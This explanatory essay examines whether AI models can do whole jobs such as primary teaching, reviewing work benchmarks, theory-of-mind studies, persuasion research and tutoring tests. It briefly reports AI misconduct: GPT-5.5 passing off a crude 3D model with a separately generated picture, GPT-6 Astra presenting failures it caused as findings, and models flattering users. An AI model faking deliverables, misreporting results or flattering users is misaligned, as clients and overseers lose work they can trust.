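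In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured model and an attractive picture made separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, and today's models are poor at operating such software. A developer who used this judge's scores in training would risk rewarding more convincing fakes. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a developer choose between them.

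Writing is a good test of how weak scoring affects a skill. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had professional writers and teachers of writing apply 14 tests of creativity to 48 short stories. Stories from the *New Yorker* passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories. When models applied the same tests, their verdicts didn't agree with the experts'. Those models are now very old, but a later experiment suggests why their stories did badly. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and models to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the model's passages after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works.

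So the model could learn to write much better than it usually did. Its ordinary training had optimised for something else, and an author's collected works gave it a better target. This favours the bundle view, at least for short passages, but there is no comparable record of a good primary school teacher's work to train a model on.

A year of teaching might be scored by how much the class has learned by July. A teacher who spends 25 hours a week with her class for 39 weeks and makes two decisions a minute will make 117,000 decisions, and the score doesn't show which of them mattered. Classes also differ for reasons that no teacher controls. Suppose that the average results of similar classes vary by 0.25 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread), and that a better way of responding to pupils' mistakes adds 0.01 SD. A developer would need about 5,000 classes taught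 each way for the full year to detect the difference with reasonable confidence.

Scores available soon after a course can reward teaching that leaves students less prepared for later ones. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives them the same exams. Professors whose students did better in an introductory course also tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in later, more advanced courses. A system trained on the first exam, or on the ratings, would have learned to teach like those professors.

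Human teachers learn mainly from pupils' faces, exercise books and colleagues rather than from end-of-year results, and they start the job already knowing a great deal about children. A developer could imitate this by asking experienced teachers to mark a model's individual replies, in the hope that good replies add up to a good year of teaching. This training is indirect because there is no score for the whole job, and how well it will work is an empirical question.

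### Tests on paid work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR rated its own test tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as irreversible mistakes, a situation that changes while you act, and unstated success criteria. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they were improving at a similar rate on both. However, METR's tasks were all fairly tidy. The average score was about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The playground quarrel has all three of the features listed above, so we can infer little about it from these results.

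OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to ordinary office work. It has 1,320 tasks from nine industries, which OpenAI developed with professionals averaging 14 years' experience, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Experts compare a model's document, slides or spreadsheet with a professional's without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time on a set of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, and the older GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*. That December, OpenAI claimed 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis also runs a variant, which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with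 1,890 points, but those points rate models against each other and don't measure how often a professional would still win.

A month after GDPval came out, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took people 29 hours on average and were worth over $140,000 in total. Human judges compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good. The best system scored 2.5%, compared with 47.6% on GDPval. Both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so the gap must come mostly from the choice of tasks. GDPval's tasks involve producing office documents, while many of the freelance projects require animations, 3D models or sets of files that have to fit together.

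Scores on the index have since risen fast. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 stood at 41.3% on 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. The score has doubled about every three months, but that pace must slow soon because one more doubling would take it to 83%. With 240 projects, the margin of error from chance is about six points either way. Fable 5.2's lead over the next model, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, is too large to be explained by chance, but Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8%, could easily be due to chance.

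The successes only partly fit the idea that models do best where checking is easy. Welingelichte Kringen lists sound effects, logos, reports and data gathering among the strengths, and says that programming projects often fail. Task length doesn't explain the pattern either. METR can summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, because longer programming tasks are harder for models. Center for AI Safety found no such relationship on the freelance projects. Models fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The hardest projects have many parts that must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

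Even a score near 100% wouldn't mean that whole jobs had been automated. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that improve on the index and on GDPval to become more useful in practice, but they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The freelance projects include no conversations with the client and no work that lasts for months.

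Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing how the organisation does things. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

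Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once models master it, the remaining tasks will always seem beyond them. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on the remaining tasks. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which can finish two in five of the freelance projects.

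### Ability, context or adoption

Models may fall short in jobs because they lack an ability, because they lack the context an employee has, or because employers are slow to use what already works. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for the next two years.

The Remote Labor Index tests ability almost exclusively, because the brief and the files contain most of what a worker needs, and no company has to reorganise before the test can run. The best model still failed 59% of the projects in November, so a lack of ability explains part of the gap. Scores have risen fast enough to suggest that developers can supply much of the missing ability. If they can keep doing so, the best score should pass 80% well before the end of 2028. If hard-to-check work needs something that current training can't supply, the score should stall on projects whose many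 parts have to agree, and letting models revise their work or giving them more background will hardly help. Maintainers would also keep rejecting a large share of code that passes its tests, even after a round of comments.

If models fall short at whole jobs because they lack context, they should do far better when given what a new employee gets. A company could test this by giving one copy of a model only the task, and another copy the task, the staff handbook, a year of past work and a colleague to ask. The second copy should come close to matching the employee. Jobs that depend on written records, such as handling insurance claims, should also change much sooner than jobs that depend on what people know about each other, such as teaching. One of Epoch's tasks is mild evidence against this explanation. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but it didn't use them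 well and produced a chart with too much information.

It already looks doubtful that adoption will simply be slow, with models matching professionals on tests like these by the end of 2028 while most workplaces look much as they do now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, postings for writing fell by 32% in 2025 and those for translation by 20%, according to third-party counts in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level projects fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Clients can stop posting small jobs without reorganising anything.

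Such counts can't prove that AI caused the fall, though Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Not all the work is disappearing, either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that asking a chatbot for a translation is shallow adoption. They expect adoption to lag decades behind AI's abilities where mistakes are serious, because institutions and regulators have to change first. A school would have to decide who is responsible for a child's education before it let an AI system run a class. If they're right, the gap in AI adoption between work that clients can stop buying and work that an institution is responsible for should widen over the next two years, even where models do the tasks equally well.

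## Whether models understand other people well enough to work with them

A school deciding whether to give a class to an AI system would ask who would be responsible for its mistakes and whether it could tell when a child was confused, bored or frightened. Recognising those states takes theory of mind, which includes understanding that other people may know or feel different things from you.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used two dolls to test whether children understand that someone else can believe something untrue. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the researcher asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move and still believes the marble is there. Most children under four answer "the box", which is where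 they themselves know the marble is. Psychologists call this a false-belief test.

### Saying what someone believes

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written tests of theory of mind and concluded that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds. He thought that either the models had this ability or psychologists had to rethink the tests they used to detect it in people.

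Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing the stories slightly. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as her belief. When he kept the bag opaque but added that Sam can't read, it gave 98%. He argued that one such failure can outweigh many successes. A machine that answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but can't do 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, because a test that is sound for children can be misleading when given to a machine that may reach its answers in another way. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025),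 in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, also want researchers to rule out simpler explanations first, such as learned associations, as they do when studying animals.

The results on the altered stories are harder to interpret than they first seemed. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what it holds. Stating this explicitly removes many of the errors, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), so part of the problem was reasoning about containers rather than about minds. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations.

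The main part of that study compared how well models and people understand false beliefs, hints, irony, social blunders and stories about things like deception. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except the blunders. In one blunder, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When Strachan and colleagues asked which answer was more likely, it got every item right. It could evidently draw the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

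Later results on ordinary questions are similar. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* recounts that six models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original trials. At least in 2024, models did worse on deliberately difficult stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a model is likely to get wrong. GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on them.

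### Using it without a prompt

Teachers are rarely asked what a child believes, but they have to consider it when deciding what to do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can use what they infer about someone's beliefs as well as state it when asked. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories, with three questions about each. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps and walks to the till. The model is asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

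| Model | Says what the person knows | Predicts what the person will do | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% suggest a consistent mistake, probably that the model judges Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. Giving the model time to reason doesn't reliably prevent this. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and her neighbour sees her pass but has no reason to suspect a snake. Told to reason step by step, GPT-4o wrote that a neighbour who knew or suspected there was a snake would keep away, and so predicted that the neighbour would call animal control.

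The first question helps the model by mentioning what Mary knows, but the second leaves it to infer that her knowledge matters. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about Mary's knowledge, the accuracy of its predictions rose from 67% to 97% and that of its judgments from 25% to 84%. With the same reminder, GPT-4o's judgments reached only 42%. In a lesson, nobody gives the model this reminder, so it might begin its reply to the girl who answered "four tenths" by correcting her, even if it would answer, when asked, that she is embarrassed.

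Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open models to find out whether models lack the ability to understand other people or fail to use it. On the same stories, Llama 3.1 8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and a reminder plus brief training of some added parameters on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%, so the model had much of the ability but wasn't using it. Putting the related question and answer in the prompt also improved Llama's predictions, but it cut the accuracy of its judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%, so developers who improve one social skill can't assume that the others will improve too.

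The evidence on stronger models is better, though there is less of it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and have to pick the same word without communicating. For example, one copy might be a baker and the other a florist, with the words "bread", "bouquet", "wedding" and "number". If each knows the other's profession, "wedding" suits both. If only the baker knows, it should expect the florist to choose "bouquet", based on the florist's own profession, and choose the same word. If neither knows, the only sensible choice is "number", which is unrelated to either profession.

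Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, met on the right word in only 20% to 30% of the one-sided games, though random choice would succeed only about 6% of the time. Rocca and colleagues looked at the models' written reasoning and found that they often failed because they confused their own knowledge with their partner's.

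The game had only ten sets of words, all generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a model's own copy is an unusually easy partner to predict. Still, the leading model's remaining weakness resembles the one in the crisps story, since it made mistakes when nobody pointed out that someone else didn't know something. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026, and scores on such tests have tended to rise quickly.

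### Keeping track of people over time

The Sally-Anne story, a false-belief test, gives all the relevant facts in a few sentences. In a class of thirty, each child has an opinion of the other 29, 870 in all, and a quarrel at lunch can change several of them. The teacher has to notice which remarks matter, revise what she thought last week and remember which child each conclusion was about. A model could pass every false-belief test and still be unable to do this, because the tests never require it to drop an earlier conclusion.

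Researchers have measured this ability much less. In DynToM, a test from 2025, models read a series of scenes and answer questions about how the characters' beliefs and feelings have changed. Saxena and colleagues tested their three models on it, and they scored 13.0%, 19.7% and 35.7%. The lowest score is about what guessing would give, since each question has seven or eight options. Worked examples raised the middle model's score to 32.6%. All three models are small, so these results don't show how well a frontier model would do.

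Larger models had trouble with a simpler version of the problem in 2025. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested 15 models with simulated users who gave their requirements a piece at a time instead of all at once. Performance fell by 39% on average. The models tended to guess early what the user wanted and then stick to the guess.

Giving a model a person's earlier writing may do little to help it predict how that person thinks. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a scientist's earlier papers to work out how that scientist would approach a new topic. On a scale from 1 to 5 for sharing the scientist's basic assumptions, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 without the papers and 3.02 with them, and Qwen 3 scored 3.51 both times. With the papers, the models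 did get slightly better at avoiding methods that the scientist had criticised. This is weak evidence, because another language model gave the scores and writing the introduction to a scientific paper is very different from talking with a child. But it gives some reason to doubt that good notes could replace a teacher's memory of her class.

### Persuading, comforting and bargaining

Live conversation tests all of this together, and models now beat experts at persuading people in typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 such conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A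 control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points compared with that group, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, and they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised donations to Save the Children by 6.6p per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3p.

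Most of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. A persuader can therefore do very well at this task without reading the other person closely. Human persuaders who relied on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts, so understanding someone may help little with this task.

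Even so, an AI that ties with coached champions at their own pace is a very capable conversationalist. Participants in the fundraising experiment also rated it more empathetic than the fundraisers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the persuaders were strangers, and that the result may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. This caution may apply to the teacher's call to the boy's mother, because the two have already met twice.

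Giving emotional support means responding to another person over time. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a language model they had trained for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, users' depression had improved by over 0.8 SD more than that of people on a waiting list, a large effect. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist. However, clinicians were monitoring the conversations, and because the comparison group got no treatment, the trial doesn't show whether a human therapist would have done better.

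Studies of negotiation are weaker evidence of how well models deal with people, because many of them set models against each other. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues described a competition in which AI agents with instructions from human entrants bargained more than 180,000 times. Warmer agents generally did better. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share, but a human opponent might remember that dominance in later negotiations.

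### Flattery

Training on people's approval can teach a model to please them at their own expense, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then had participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering model or one that didn't flatter. Those who talked to the flattering model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more eager to use it again.

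Suppose two girls quarrel at lunch and each tells a language model her side of the story. The model assures each of them that she behaved reasonably, and both give it a good rating. A developer who trained the model on those ratings would reinforce answers that make the quarrel worse. Better theory of mind wouldn't fix this, since a model has to understand a user fairly well to know what will please her. The problem is the training reward, which would have to depend on whether the girls were speaking to each other later that week.

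### Whether it matters who is speaking

Michael Inzlicht and colleagues argue in *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024) that a machine's expressions of empathy can help people, whether or not the machine feels anything. Human carers get tired and find it easier to sympathise with people like themselves, while a model can respond patiently to everyone at any hour. On this view, we should judge a machine's empathy only by whether it leaves people better off.

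In *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry points out that people have limited time and attention, so when someone spends them on you, it shows that you matter to that person. A model gives the same attention to anyone without sacrificing anything, so its sympathy can't show that you matter to it, however well worded.

Perry later worked with Matan Rubin and others (2025) on nine studies that directly tested how much the source matters. The 6,282 participants received replies to their accounts of emotional experiences. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers labelled some as coming from a person. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) varied the writer and the label separately. AI-written replies made people feel more heard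 than human-written ones, but the label "AI" made them feel less heard. Persuasion seems to be different, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less convincing.

These experiments show that a system with all of a counsellor's skill might still comfort people less than the counsellor would, if they know what it is. They can't show that models understand people less well, because the words are the same under both labels. If anything, Yin's results suggest that the models chose their words better. The experiments also don't show how long the penalty lasts, since participants were reacting to brief messages from a stranger. Nor is the penalty always large enough to put AI behind people. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found that outside readers, who weren't the ones asking for help, rated AI's replies as more compassionate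 than those of trained crisis workers, even when they knew who had written which.

Suppose a lonely boy writes every evening to someone he believes is a teacher, grows happier, and later learns that it was a program. Inzlicht's side can say the program helped him, although somebody lied to him. Perry's side can say he never had a person who had chosen to care about him, though he thought he did. Both sides may agree on what the program can do, so further tests of its theory of mind would not settle their disagreement.

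A teacher who makes a mistake may have to apologise, or even lose her job. A model can write the apology but has nothing to lose. A school or company could accept the liability instead, as an airline does for its autopilot, though some parents would still want to speak to the person responsible face to face. It is harder to find a substitute for the situation a teacher shares with her pupils. When she settles a quarrel between girls in her class, they know that she will be in the room with them tomorrow and will have to live with her decision too.

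## What teaching demands, part by part

Teachers spend only a little of their week settling quarrels. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists other tasks for elementary school teachers, including preparing lessons, adapting them to pupils' different needs, enforcing rules, watching pupils' social development and health, and meeting parents. The list shows how varied the job is but not what makes it hard; for example, it covers adapting lessons to pupils' needs in a single line.

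In 1986 Lee Shulman, an education researcher at Stanford, gave the name "pedagogical content knowledge" to part of what such lists leave out. It is the knowledge of a subject that someone needs to teach it, including which examples make an idea clear, what pupils find difficult, and which wrong ideas they bring with them. If a pupil says that 3/4 + 1/6 = 4/10, any mathematician can see that she is wrong. A good primary teacher also knows that she probably added the top numbers together and then the bottom numbers, and that trying 1/2 + 1/2 will show her the problem, because her method gives 2/4, which is only a half.

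Together, O*NET and Shulman suggest that teaching has nine parts: knowing the subject, diagnosing a misconception, choosing the next step, holding back the answer, motivating pupils, running a group, planning a year, duties of care, and dealing with parents. Tutoring consists mostly of the first five. This division misses how a teacher can do several parts at once. When the teacher told the girl that lots of people add fractions that way, she was diagnosing, motivating and dealing with the laugh at the back in one sentence. Still, researchers have tested models on the parts and hardly ever on the whole job.

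### Diagnosis by arithmetic

Computer tutors were diagnosing pupils long before language models. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, keeps one number for each pupil and skill, the probability $p$ that she has learned it. The program also needs the chance $s$ that a pupil who knows the skill slips and answers wrongly, and the chance $g$ that one who doesn't know it guesses right. After a right answer, the new estimate is

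$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)g}$$

Suppose $p$ is 40%, $s$ is 10% and $g$ is 20%. Of 100 pupils, 40 know the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. The other 60 don't know it, and 12 of them guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 right answers come from pupils who know the skill, and the estimate rises to 75%. The program then allows for learning from the exercise. If a pupil who doesn't know the skill has a 10% chance of learning it at each step, the estimate becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 77.5%. A second right answer would raise it to about 94%. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to about 8%, or 17% after allowing for learning.

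The calculation doesn't account for why a pupil went wrong. A boy who answers "ten twelfths" has found a common denominator and then added nine and two incorrectly. The girl who answered "four tenths" doesn't know what a denominator is for. Both answers lower the estimate by the same amount, though the pupils need quite different help. A developer can track each misconception separately, but someone has to list them first. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a poor list produces estimates that are consistent but educationally wrong. The calculation also leaves out whether the girl wants to go on. After the laugh, she might be able to do the next sum and still refuse to try.

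Language models can use richer evidence because they can read a pupil's explanation in her own words. But a tutoring system may estimate what a pupil knows and then not use the estimate. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only 20 of the systems kept an explicit estimate of what the learner knew, and 14 of those used it to choose what to do. They cite a study by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou, which found that models' teaching responded only weakly to information about a student's errors.

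### How models choose what to teach

A teacher can decide what to say next by working out what the learner doesn't know, or by following a rule of thumb, such as always mentioning the most valuable fact. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests which of the two methods language models use, with a game that people had played in an earlier study.

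In the game, a student moves down a map of connected circles and collects the points in each circle she visits. She knows only some of the connections and takes the best route she knows. The teacher sees the whole map and the route she took, and may reveal one connection. In an example from the instructions, the student passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The second circle also connects to one worth 3. She would have taken that connection if she had known about it, so the teacher can infer that she didn't. Revealing it raises her score to 6.

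An ideal teacher considers every set of connections $K$ that the student might know, given her route, and gives each possible connection $x$ the value

$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{route})\,\big[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\big]$$

Here $V(K)$ is the best score the student can get if she knows only $K$, so $U(x)$ is the average improvement from telling her about $x$. The main rule of thumb adds the points at the two ends of each connection and picks the highest total. It gives the right answer in the example above, but it ignores the student's route, so it can recommend a connection she has just used.

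Twelve models played, including GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran most models as 30 to 40 separate "teachers", each of which saw 40 maps and got no feedback. Most models scored close to the ideal teacher, and the ideal teacher's formula described their choices better than any rule of thumb. People had split into two groups, one near the ideal and one that relied on rules of thumb. Maps that were hard for people were usually hard for the models too, except for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

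In another experiment, the teachers first had to mark three connections that the student probably didn't know. This exercise had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it. The models marked sensible connections, but they didn't reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. Most were already doing well, so they may have had little room to improve. Still, a developer can't assume that a tutor which correctly identifies what a student doesn't know will use that information when it teaches.

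Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned a shortcut that leads to the same choices as reasoning about the student. The student in the game is much simpler than a child. She plans perfectly and lacks only facts, whereas the girl with the fractions has a wrong rule. The game is good evidence that models can pick the most useful thing to tell an ideal learner, but it doesn't test whether they can explain it clearly or whether the learner is still listening.

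### Scores for tutoring, and who awards them

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on seven tasks from school mathematics tutoring. A program can mark some of them, such as solving the problem or finding the first wrong step in a pupil's work. To grade the models' replies to pupils, the researchers trained a small reward model on pairs of better and worse tutoring replies, then counted how often it scored a model's reply higher than a human teacher's.

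| Model | Solves the problem | Finds the first mistake | Reply preferred to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 47% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 41% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 37% | 50% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 57% | 64% |

The Qwen model, a specialist in mathematics, was good at solving problems but terrible at tutoring. *TeachBench* (2026) likewise treats teaching as an ability distinct from solving problems. The tiny Llama model got two in five problems wrong, yet its replies scored as well as those of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. This casts doubt on the reward model that graded them, which may be better at recognising the form of a good hint than at recognising whether the hint leads towards a solution. In March 2026 the project's leaderboard still listed only the paper's eight models, so it had no results for recent ones.

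More recent models are better at finding mistakes, at least in tidy material. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which covers the forces in structures such as bridges, every model found nearly all of the errors planted in artificial student work. Real pupils' mistakes are often harder to follow.

Scale Labs' *TutorBench* has 1,490 examples from science, mathematics and computing, over half of them with images such as handwritten work. Expert tutors wrote a separate list of criteria for each example, and a model loses five points for a serious failure such as giving the answer when the student wanted a hint. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the responses, and on 250 examples it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

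In late November 2026 Meta's Muse Spark led with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55.7%. The table had no model newer than Muse Spark, which came out in April. Meta owns almost half of Scale AI, the company behind the test, so it would help to have another grader confirm the results. The scores are low partly because Scale kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored under 50%. A more telling result is that an earlier group of 16 models was weakest at offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies, meeting only 37.4% of the criteria for them. These are central to Shulman's pedagogical content knowledge.

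*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests what models do when a pupil refuses to work, gets upset or stops paying attention. A language model wrote its 923 short dialogues from published case studies of real pupils. The model being tested acts as the tutor and writes either the next reply or a plan for the coming weeks. It succeeds if it does at least one thing that helped the pupil in the case study. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, succeeding in 67.0% of immediate replies and 43.3% of plans, or 55.8% overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses, and other graders gave consistent results.

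Some of the models' failures are easy to recognise. One girl refused to present her work because she thought it was wrong, and called herself stupid. In the case study, checking that the work was right before she presented it helped. Every model told her that mistakes are fine, which left her believing she had made one. A nervous boy was helping to teach a science lesson, and the models kept prompting him to breathe or speak up when they should have let him lead. Llama 4 Maverick told pupils to "take a deep breath" in half of its immediate replies.

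No teachers took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. A teacher might also handle a case well in a way the original study didn't test. Models did only slightly better when they could choose from four strategies. Opus 4.7 picked the documented one 63.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but some of the other options may also have been reasonable.

An AI tutor's score depends a lot on how it is graded. Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, trained a small grading model, which gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 82.9% and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 80.8% for finding mistakes and giving guidance. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) found, with small open models, that the choice of scoring criterion affected measured success more than any change the researchers made to the tutors. The gap between a score of 83% on one test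 and 56% on another may therefore reflect how each test defines good tutoring rather than a difference in skill.

In one part of *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Handshake AI, 51 experienced tutors compared lesson plans that different models had written for an hour of preparation for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. The tutors tended to prefer plans by Anthropic's models, particularly Opus. They compared the plans only with one another, so we can't tell how a tutor's own plan would have done.

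### Why models give answers away

An ordinary assistant asked to add three quarters and one sixth will usually say eleven twelfths and show the steps. During its training, people compared replies to single questions, and a full, correct solution generally looks more helpful than a question in return. The benefit of withholding the answer appears only later, when the pupil has to work alone, and by then the rater has already judged the reply. Training on tasks with checkable answers strengthens the habit, because it rewards the model for reaching the right answer rather than for helping someone else reach it.

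A tutor that never gives answers would also be a bad one, since a pupil who has been stuck for twenty minutes may need to be told the answer. The tutor has to guide her while she can still work it out herself. The tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) did this by stepping in after each error, which improved learning, but personalised explanations had no detectable effect. A tutor also has to cope with pupils who keep demanding the answer.

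The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to teach. When Macina and colleagues told GPT-4o to nudge the student, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming her, their reward model scored its replies higher than the teacher's 82% of the time, up from 50%. Google went further with LearnLM, training the 2024 version, according to Macina and colleagues, on a mixture of machine-written and teacher-created material, with extra weight on the latter. Developers can then use reinforcement learning as they would for any assistant, but reward the replies that teach better.

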